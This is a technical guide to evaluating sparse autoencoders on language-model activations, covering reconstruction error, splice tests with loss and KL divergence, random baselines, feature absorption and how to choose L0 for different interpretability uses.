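The table starts with the checks that cost least and that could invalidate the later ones.

| Symptom | Suspect | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes greatly without PC1 or first positions, or on longer passages | The measurement, or the training context length | Fix the comparison before changing the SAE |
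| The error is much higher on one kind of text | Training data unlike the test data | Train on a broader mix |
| Many features are dead, or the error was still falling when training stopped | Too few working features, or too few tokens | Prevent dead features; train for longer |
| Rescaling the reconstruction or refitting active features mostly raises activations | Shrinkage | Refit, or train without L1 |
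| A search over the same dictionary at the same L0 does much better than refitting | The encoder | Use a stronger encoder, or search at test time |
| A linear map predicts much of the error, and the worst tokens share subjects or phrases | Missing features | Widen the dictionary |
| The worst tokens are those with the most active features | L0 too low | Allow more active features |
| None of these changes helps much | Dense or nonlinear structure | Accept the error and report it |

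A dictionary can have high error on unfamiliar text even when it is wide enough, because that text differs from its training data. Dorrell derived conditions that an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy on its data, and found that real SAEs meet them on their training set but increasingly fail to on datasets further from it. Widening the dictionary without changing the training data would not help much with this kind of error.

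The encoder test needs refitting as a control because the search also corrects shrinkage. If the search alone produces a large gain on an L1 SAE, that gain could come from correcting shrinkage or from overcoming the encoder's limits.

A second run with twice as many features at the same L0 directly tests whether width is the limit. As a rough yardstick, going from 24,576 to 49,152 features in the GPT-2 table lowered the error by 9%. A much larger drop means the first dictionary was missing a lot. A drop of 2% or 3% means width is no longer the main problem, provided the wider run had enough training tokens.

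A different architecture might help if neither more width nor a higher L0 does. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse features to represent the parts of the activation that are hard to describe sparsely. They also tried predicting the error from SAE reconstructions of neighbouring parts of the model, such as the previous layer's output, but each reconstruction explained at most about 10% of the error.

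## Testing the reconstruction inside the language model

Reconstruction errors of the same size can raise a language model's loss by very different amounts, depending on which parts of the activation they affect. To measure the increase, researchers run the model on held-out text twice, once normally and once with x̂ replacing x at every token, and compare the losses. To calculate loss recovered, they run the model a third time with the baseline in place of x.

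Splicing the true x back in is a useful check on the evaluation code, because it should reproduce the first loss exactly. The code should also skip padding tokens, which fill short passages out to a fixed length, because they are easy to predict and can hide the increase in loss.

This test is strict for a residual-stream SAE because every later layer reads from the residual stream. Anything missing from x̂ is therefore missing for the rest of the computation. With an SAE on an MLP, the test replaces only what that MLP adds to the stream, and the rest passes through unchanged.

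### Loss increase and KL divergence

The simplest result of the test is the increase in next-token loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An increase of 0.1 nats means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 10%.

Loss ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If splicing changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same although the model's second choice is now different. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence does register the change:

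KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the original probability of each token, q is its probability after splicing, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example, KL is 0.42 nats.

If the original model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the average loss increase would equal the average KL. KL is a better measure than loss increase of whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Some researchers doubt that every change in the model's probabilities matters, since changes among unlikely tokens may be noise.

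### Equal explained variance, unequal damage

Explained variance weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, but the damage from a reconstruction error depends on how much later layers use that direction. Suppose x has a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second. An SAE with a squared error of 1 along the first direction explains 90% of the variance and does no harm. An SAE that omits the second direction has the same squared error and also explains 90% of the variance, but it removes everything the later layers use.

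For a small error e = x̂ − x, the damage is approximately

KL ≈ ½eᵀFe

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. The squared error is eᵀe, which treats all directions alike.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports splice tests for the TopK SAEs described earlier.

| Model | Original loss | Loss increase | Explained variance | Outside PC1 |
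|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.96 | 0.081 | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-70m | 4.54 | 0.176 | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 99.0% | 85.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 99.96% | 67.0% |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have almost the same original loss, and their SAEs have the same width and L0 and similar scores outside PC1. Yet splicing in the reconstruction raises Pythia-160M's loss by twice as much as GPT-2 small's. Pythia-70m has the highest score outside PC1, but its loss increase is also more than double GPT-2 small's.

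Two SAEs for the same model can also have similar explained variance but different loss increases. The paper also trained SAEs on activations with PC1 removed, then added the exact PC1 component back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this raised explained variance only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but cut the loss increase by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. The score outside PC1 reflected the improvement, rising from 67% to 78%.

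MSE better indicates how much a reconstruction harms the model's predictions when the SAEs being compared have the same type and L0. Gao and colleagues found that for such SAEs on GPT-2, KL divergence and the increase in loss both follow a power law in the MSE as width varies. The relationship differs between types, and at the same MSE their TopK SAEs harmed the predictions less than L1 or gated SAEs did.

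No large part of the error seems harmless. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to reconstructions in Gemma 2 9B. Each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

### Loss recovered and the zero baseline

Loss recovered compares the damage from splicing with the damage from the baseline:

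loss recovered = (baseline loss − spliced-in loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The fraction of loss recovered depends heavily on its denominator, the increase in loss caused by zeroing the activations. Bloom's layer 6 SAE raises GPT-2's loss by 0.142 and recovers 98.6%, which implies that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by about 10 nats, from 3.3 to roughly 13.4. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. Zeroing erases both the current token and its context, so the model makes the same prediction everywhere, and that prediction evidently puts too much probability on the wrong tokens.

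On this scale, an SAE that reduced GPT-2 to uniform guessing would still score about 25%. One that raised the loss by one nat would score 90%, although perplexity would rise from 27 to 74. Scores for residual-stream SAEs therefore cluster in the high nineties, where a difference of one percentage point corresponds to about 0.1 nats.

The same SAEs get more widely spread scores when the baseline raises the model's loss less. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces activations with their dataset average instead of zeros. If that gave GPT-2 a loss of 8, Bloom's SAE would recover 97% and the SAE that raises the loss by a full nat would recover 79%.

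For the same reason, scores for MLPs and the residual stream are not comparable. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations of their one-layer model and recovered 79% of the loss with 4,096 features, relative to zeroing the MLP. Zeroing the MLP leaves the embedding and the attention output in place, so it raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream. If it raised the loss by 0.68 nats, a reconstruction that scored 79% would increase the loss by as much as Bloom's did at 98.6%.

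Bricken and colleagues' widest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. But they warned against reading these figures as the fraction of the layer they had explained, because not all their features were clearly interpretable and they expected a long tail of features, with each further gain needing more features than the last.

A model can also stop working when reconstructions are spliced in, even if loss recovered is high. In *Line of Sight* (2025), SAEs for a model that processes images and text achieved loss recovered competitive with language-only SAEs, measured on text like the training data and using the zero baseline. Splicing in reconstructions for image tokens alone slightly lowered the model's accuracy on questions about images. Splicing them in at every token reduced accuracy almost to chance and made the answers incoherent. The paper suggests this happened because the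 SAEs had trained mostly on captions and simple instructions, whereas the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

### How much training the damage undoes

Gao and colleagues proposed comparing the spliced model with models trained using less compute. Language-model loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute would train a model to the same loss as the spliced model. For their dictionary of 16 million features in GPT-4, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the activations.

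The two figures describe the same reconstruction. Most of the 98.2% comes from abilities that take little training to learn, such as predicting common words and simple phrases. Further improvements take more training as the loss falls, so an increase of 0.5 nats undoes far more training in a strong model than in a weak one.

Calculating the compute equivalent requires a curve of loss against compute for similar models, which most researchers don't have. The Pythia family offers a rough substitute, because its models differ in size but were trained on the same number of tokens. In the tests above, splicing an SAE into Pythia-6.9B gives a loss of 3.205. Pythia-1.4B without an SAE has a loss of 3.190 on the same text, so the spliced model performs slightly worse than one with a fifth of its parameters.

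The damage is milder in Pythia-160M, where the loss with the reconstruction spliced in is 4.11. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the original losses of Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M gives an equivalent size of about 130 million parameters. This estimate is crude, because it uses only two models and many of their parameters are in the embeddings, but it is easier to interpret than the figure of 98% loss recovered.

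### Results on GPT-2 small

Bloom measured a loss of about 3.3 for the original model. When he spliced in his SAEs one at a time, the loss was 3.32 at layer 0, 3.33 at layer 1 and 3.37 at layer 2. It stayed between 3.44 and 3.48 from layer 3 to layer 9, then rose to 3.52 and 3.57 in the last two layers.

Ranking the layers by loss increase gives a different order from ranking them by explained variance. The layer 3 SAE explains 97.0% of the variance and the layer 9 SAE only 92.1%, but the loss is slightly higher with the layer 3 SAE. Layer 11 has the largest loss increase, although its SAE explains more variance than those at layers 7 to 10. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with TopK SAEs, where normalised MSE improved in the last two layers while the effect on predictions got worse.

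They also found that the first position has the lowest normalised MSE, but in most layers reconstructing it increases the loss more than reconstructing other positions does. The exceptions are the very early layers and the final one, where the first position's activations are closer to normal size. Averaging over all positions hides this larger increase because each passage has only one first token.

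A deeper model shows the opposite trend across layers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports a KL of 12.05 bits (8.35 nats) after splicing at layer 4 and 1.11 bits (0.77 nats) at layer 30. At layer 4, the spliced model's top prediction matched the original's on fewer than 1% of tokens. The SAE may have lost essential information there, or later layers may have amplified a small error. To distinguish these explanations, the paper measures the mismatch immediately after the splice or one layer later, then tracks how it grows through later layers.

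Passage length affected Bloom's results more than the choice of layer did. In the retest on long passages described earlier, the loss was 5.95 at layer 1 and 4.29 at layer 7, compared with Bloom's 3.33 and 3.45. The 5.95 is an average that includes the first 128 tokens of each passage, so the loss on later tokens must have been even higher.

In the retest, explained variance at layer 1 improved from 92% to 95% when the researcher switched to OpenWebText, but the spliced-in loss worsened from 5.95 to 6.45. The original loss on OpenWebText was about 3.3, so harder text cannot explain a loss that high.

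### Results on Pythia-70m

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues spliced an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70m, and the model's perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 25 to 40. This means its loss rose by ln(40/25) = 0.47 nats. The newer TopK SAE in the table above raised the same model's loss by 0.176. The smaller increase suggests that SAE training has improved, but the two tests also used different layers and texts.

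### Replacing features with their explanations

Splicing can also test how well researchers understand the features. They predict each feature's activation from its written description instead of using the encoder's activations, reconstruct x from the predictions and measure the loss. Bricken and colleagues considered this but estimated that a straightforward version with 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens.

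Gao and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using short token patterns as the descriptions. In the best case, the resulting model predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the current token. Wider dictionaries with fewer active features did better. But the loss was much higher than with the SAE's own activations, so the patterns missed most of what the SAE had preserved.

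### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared the errors of Bloom's SAEs with random errors of the same length. For each token, he measured the distance between x and x̂, then moved x by that distance in a random direction. Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions raised KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much.

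The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the SAE, so the gap did not come from a few extreme tokens. When Gurnee replaced only one token in each passage, the SAE error still raised KL more than twice as much as the random error, so the gap did not come from errors at many positions reinforcing one another either. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the SAE error raised KL only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as the random error.

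Correcting the length of the vectors did not close the gap, so Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as the cause. This rescaling corrects shrinkage only partly, but even the fine-tuning in Pythia-70m closed only about a fifth of the loss gap, which is too little to explain a factor of two or more.

One possible explanation was that SAE errors lie along directions the model uses. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the reconstruction omits that feature's contribution, which affects what later layers compute. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the later layers use, so an error along it changes each of their inputs only slightly. In the earlier formula, the sensitivity to a random error is the average over all directions, including the many that hardly matter.

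The comparison may also have been unfair. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so an error spread evenly over all 768 dimensions is unlike any difference between real activations.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried a more realistic baseline in related experiments on GPT-2. They moved x towards another activation, either a real one or a random one with matching mean and covariance. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that the direction from x to another activation includes −x, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. They found that removing part of the activation did more damage than other changes of the same length, which makes the baseline flawed.

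Lee and Heimersheim's replacement baseline uses the difference between two activations other than x. If activations are sums of underlying features, this difference is also a combination of those features. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and evenly spread random errors, but the new baseline's average KL was generally much closer to that of the SAE errors. At layer 6, the two averages were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values.

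So on average, SAE errors are not unusually harmful compared with realistic errors. But the match between SAE errors and the new baseline varies considerably by layer, and some of Gurnee's observations remain unexplained. In his tests on single tokens, some reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error while others were far worse, and the tokens that did badly at one layer tended to do badly at others. Lee and Heimersheim mostly compared averages, which they acknowledge may hide important differences.

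Matching a realistic random error is also a modest achievement, because an SAE with limited capacity should ideally leave out whatever affects the model's output least, so that its errors do less damage than random ones. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions come closer to this. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, moving x along these SAEs' error directions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which KL rose steeply. For ordinary SAEs, the curve stayed close to that of the realistic baseline.

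*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures sensitivity by how far a change moves the activations after the final layer. It uses this measure instead of KL because plots of KL tend to obscure the plateau in which small changes have little effect.

### What to report from a splice test

The most useful figures are the original loss and the increase after splicing, because readers who also know the baseline loss can calculate other measures from them. A report of loss recovered should state whether the baseline was zeros or the mean, and give the baseline's loss. KL is worth adding, with its unit (nats or bits), because it takes no extra model runs. Reporting KL for a realistic random error of the same length would also help readers judge whether the SAE's errors are unusually damaging.

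The test should include passages of the length used in training and longer ones. If an SAE works only up to 128 tokens, testing only on short passages will miss the problem, and testing only on long ones will make the SAE look bad everywhere. Plotting the loss increase by token position shows whether the SAE fails throughout or only at later positions, and also shows the increase at the first token.

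### Replacing several layers at once

Researchers often want to use SAEs at several layers together to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. All the results above come from replacing activations at one site at a time, so they do not measure the combined increase in loss. If the increases for Bloom's twelve SAEs added up, the total would be about 1.7 nats, and GPT-2's perplexity would rise from 27 to more than 140.

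The actual figure could be lower if later SAEs lose some of the same information as earlier ones. It could also be higher, because each later SAE would receive activations computed from imperfect reconstructions, and it might reconstruct these poorly since it was not trained on them. It is best to measure the loss directly, with the exact combination of SAEs spliced in.

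## Deciding whether the dictionary is usable

The limiting case described earlier, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, reconstructs perfectly but explains nothing about the model. Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but they can still have low reconstruction error and poor features. This is easiest to see in synthetic data, where researchers know the true features.

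### Lower error, fewer true features

Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the toy model described earlier, which stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
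| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

For both types, the SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. The most accurate SAE in the table did no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11% of the features.

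The differences in L0 explain most of this. Nine suitably spread directions can reproduce any vector in eight dimensions, just as three can in two dimensions. Finding the true directions therefore does little to lower the error of an SAE with that many active features. At an equal L0 of about four, the SAE with the lower error also recovered more features. Error is therefore most misleading when the SAEs differ in L0.

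The toy model exaggerates the problem, since Bloom's layer 8 SAE for GPT-2 small uses about 65 features in 768 dimensions. The results are also unstable. The k = 13 SAE had recovered two or three of the 22 features on average, but it recovered 18 when Bal retrained it with a deterministic version of the code.

A larger synthetic test avoids the difference in L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every SAE the correct width and target L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The usual metrics would not have revealed this difference. The result is some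 evidence against using BatchTopK by default, although TopK showed no such advantage in the paper's tests on real activations.

### Features that match but never fire

An SAE feature's decoder direction can match a true feature even when the encoder doesn't activate it at the right time. In the retrained k = 4 SAE, all 22 true features had a match, but two of the matching SAE features never fired when the true feature was present, despite cosine similarities above 0.999.

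In each case, the toy model had stored two features as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single direction for the pair. SAE activations cannot be negative, so the SAE feature fired for only one of the two. Bal calls such a match causally inert, because removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Although the SAE feature could not detect the neglected feature, it could still be used for steering, since subtracting its direction strongly raised the neglected feature's output.

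Bal then audited Bloom's layer 8 SAE using 83 concepts, including beekeeping, law and astronomy. For each concept, he wrote eight prompts about it and eight about other things, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Seven concepts matched a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, but one of those seven features never fired on its concept's prompts. With so few matches, the true rate of such failures could be from under 1% to 58%.

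The dictionary may still represent the concepts behind the 76 failures, because sixteen prompts give a noisy estimate of a direction and a concept may be spread over several features. A more worrying result is that a single SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not tell whether this feature has several meanings or the estimated directions share an irrelevant component.

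### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge features by automated interpretability, in which a language model uses a feature's description to predict where the feature fires. High scores are easier to get than they might seem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random models had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models.

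Models with random weights still receive structured input. The word "dog" has the same embedding each time it occurs, and a random network largely preserves this regularity, so an SAE can learn a "dog" feature. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the interpretability of the SAE features fell to near chance.

The results are more encouraging for small models. SAEs trained on copies of Pythia-70m with random weights had relatively low interpretability scores, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed only as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison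 because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

A different control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did this with BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy with one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting values | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
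| Decoder directions random and fixed | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well the single most relevant feature predicts a label, such as a person's profession. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

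Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. The baseline in the second row of the table is also not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a new direction. When the researchers raised this minimum to 0.95, explained variance fell to 69% and the editing score to 0.68.

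Explained variance separated trained SAEs from random ones more reliably than the other measures, with a significant difference in all 30 comparisons. The interpretability scores were closer, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE in the second row. The study did not include a small model, but running this control on GPT-2 small would take only one more training run per baseline.

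### Feature absorption

Some errors in a dictionary make the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", which is never active without the first. If both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, an SAE with a separate feature for each needs two active features on "short", with an L1 penalty of 2λ. An SAE can instead learn a "short" feature that points along the sum of the two directions, and switch off the "starts with S" feature on that word. The reconstruction is still exact, with only one active feature and a penalty of 1.41λ.

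Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a second feature fires instead. The second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the first, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

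Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's tendency to name the correct first letter. Removing it had little effect once its "starts with S" component had been taken out, which suggests that the model relied on that component. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 did not eliminate it.

Someone who reads only the texts that activate the first feature would reasonably call it "starts with S" and never see the exceptions. Finding them requires labelled examples on which the feature should fire. *SAEBench*, the standard set of SAE tests, automates this. It trains a linear probe for each first letter, looks for words where the main features contribute less along the probe's direction than they should, and checks whether other features make up the difference. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic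 Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 directions, the same number as Bloom's, and extends it to families of concepts.

### Choosing L0

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. If L0 is too low, the SAE can't represent every underlying feature on a token separately, so it reconstructs better by merging features that often occur together. If L0 is too high, the SAE can reconstruct well using directions that don't correspond to any particular underlying feature, as in the toy model.

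The best L0 may depend on whether one cares more about the directions the features learn or about which inputs they fire on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data, with L0 between 15 and 45. For most SAE types, the accuracy of feature firing peaked at an intermediate L0 and fell above it. The learned directions still matched the true ones closely at high L0.

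Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter features in Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. At low L0, features missed many words they should have fired on, and at high L0 they fired on many wrong ones. The best L0 also differed between letters, so these ranges are only a rough guide.

On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made features harder to describe with short token patterns. It also made individual features better at predicting labels and gave each feature a more limited effect on the model's output, but both of these measures got worse at k = 512.

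No single figure is enough to choose an SAE, so it makes sense to train several and compare them on the intended task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend in *SAEBench* covering L0 values from 20 to 200. For GPT-2 small, L0 values of 30, 60 and 120 would be a reasonable start.

### Whether better reconstruction helps with tasks

Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, using Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. SAEs that reconstructed better at a given L0 did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than other types but did best on five of the eight measures, and their advantage grew with width.

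Two of those five measures now look unreliable. Both involve deleting the features most associated with an attribute, such as gender, and testing how this affects classifiers for that attribute and others. In Chanin's audit, scores on both could fall as an SAE was trained for longer. On one, a perfect dictionary for the synthetic data scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker, but it still rests on the other three measures: absorption, one-feature accuracy and causal editing.

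Small differences on the remaining measures may also be noise. Chanin estimates that, with one evaluation run per SAE, a difference in one-feature accuracy has to exceed 3.5 percentage points to be reliable. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowers this threshold to 0.4 points. For automated interpretability, the threshold is 0.016. Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any of the task measures.

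There is also evidence from GPT-2 small that reconstruction and usefulness can improve together. On layer 8, Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single feature predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks. Wider dictionaries generally did better on this test and on a test of how narrowly each feature affects the output. Removing a feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10% to 14% of the model's output scores, compared with about 60% for removing one dimension of the residual stream.

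Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient, which fits most of this evidence. A large error can rule out a dictionary for some purposes, while a small error makes it worth testing further, especially if the alternatives have the same type and L0.

### A procedure for each use

How accurate the reconstruction has to be depends on what the dictionary is for. A large error is tolerable for browsing features, but not for replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions.

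| Use | What to measure | Harm from shrinkage | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing features | Whether descriptions predict firing on new text | Little | An SAE for a copy of the model with random weights |
| Detecting a concept | Precision and recall on labelled text | Missed weak cases | A linear probe on x; inserted keywords; paraphrases |
| Steering | Intended change compared with side effects | Doses based on past activations are too small | A random direction; the difference in average activations |
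| Tracing circuits | Effect of removing each feature; effect of the SAE's error | Features seem less important than they are | An SAE with random, fixed decoder directions |
| Replacing activations | Increase in loss, and KL | Directly adds to the damage | The true x; realistic random errors of the same length |

Bloom's SAE for the input to layer 8 of GPT-2 small explains 92.6% of the variance with an L0 of 65.5 and raises the loss by roughly 0.15 nats on short passages. None of the figures given earlier rules it out, but explained variance outside PC1 still needs measuring.

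The dictionary's shrinkage matters most for weak features. Dorrell's measurement implies that the activation of a feature that does not overlap with others is typically about 2.4 too low. An activation of 3 would then mean a true strength of about 5.4, and an activation of 30 would mean about 32.4.

The SAE is good enough for browsing features. The main danger is describing a feature too broadly. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can score well on some automated tests, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word. A reader can catch this by writing sentences that fit the description but differ from the top examples, then checking whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page offers this kind of text search for Bloom's layer 6 SAE.

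To test whether a dictionary can detect a concept such as legal text, one can label a few hundred passages, fit a logistic regression to x, and find the SAE features that best separate the two classes. One can then compare the features' precision and recall with the regression's on new passages, and check the misses for signs of absorption. Each feature needs its own threshold. A well-chosen threshold corrects for a constant amount of shrinkage, but it can't recover weak cases that the penalty has set to zero.

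A feature that passes may still be responding to a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that separated reasoning from ordinary text in larger models. Inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The researchers tested 248 of the rest with counterexamples written by a language model, and none reliably tracked reasoning. For legal text, the equivalent tests are putting "plaintiff" in a recipe and rewriting a contract in everyday language.

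I would use the features of Bloom's SAE to decide what to look for, and logistic regression to detect it. In Bal's audit, the feature nearest to law was also the nearest to astronomy. Chanin also cites work in which ordinary logistic regression outperformed probes built on SAE features, even when labelled data was scarce.

**Steering.** Only the decoder direction matters here, so a feature with a poor encoder can still work. Shrinkage makes a strength based on the feature's usual activation somewhat too weak, so it helps to test several. Among the seven matched features in Bal's audit, steering typically changed words related to the intended concept 2.2 times as much as words related to the other concepts. The 95% interval, 0.7 to 3.5, includes 1, which would mean no selectivity. Each feature therefore needs its own test, with the simple difference in average activations as the baseline.

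In circuit tracing, adding the error x − x̂ back to the reconstruction keeps the model's output unchanged until a feature is removed. Chanin and colleagues did this in their absorption experiments. If removing the error by itself then changes the behaviour as much as removing the main features does, the circuit is missing something important.

Shrinkage makes the problem worse by moving part of each feature's effect into the error. For Bloom's layer 8 SAE, I would refit the scale of each feature before comparing effects, or use a dictionary trained without an L1 penalty. Absorption is harder to correct. If the "starts with S" feature is missing from the circuit for the word "short", the model may still use the first letter through another feature.

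**Replacing activations.** Bloom's SAE is least suitable for this use. An increase of 0.15 nats may be acceptable for a rough experiment, but the SAE fails on longer passages and its shrinkage adds avoidable error. Training a probe on the reconstruction is no substitute for splicing it into the model, because a new probe can adapt to the reconstruction while the model's weights stay fixed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve what linear probes can read, warns that the model's own later layers may be unable to use such a reconstruction.

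OpenAI's TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small are a better starting point because they have no shrinkage. However, Gao and colleagues trained them on passages of only 64 tokens, so anyone planning to use them on longer text should first plot the loss increase by token position.
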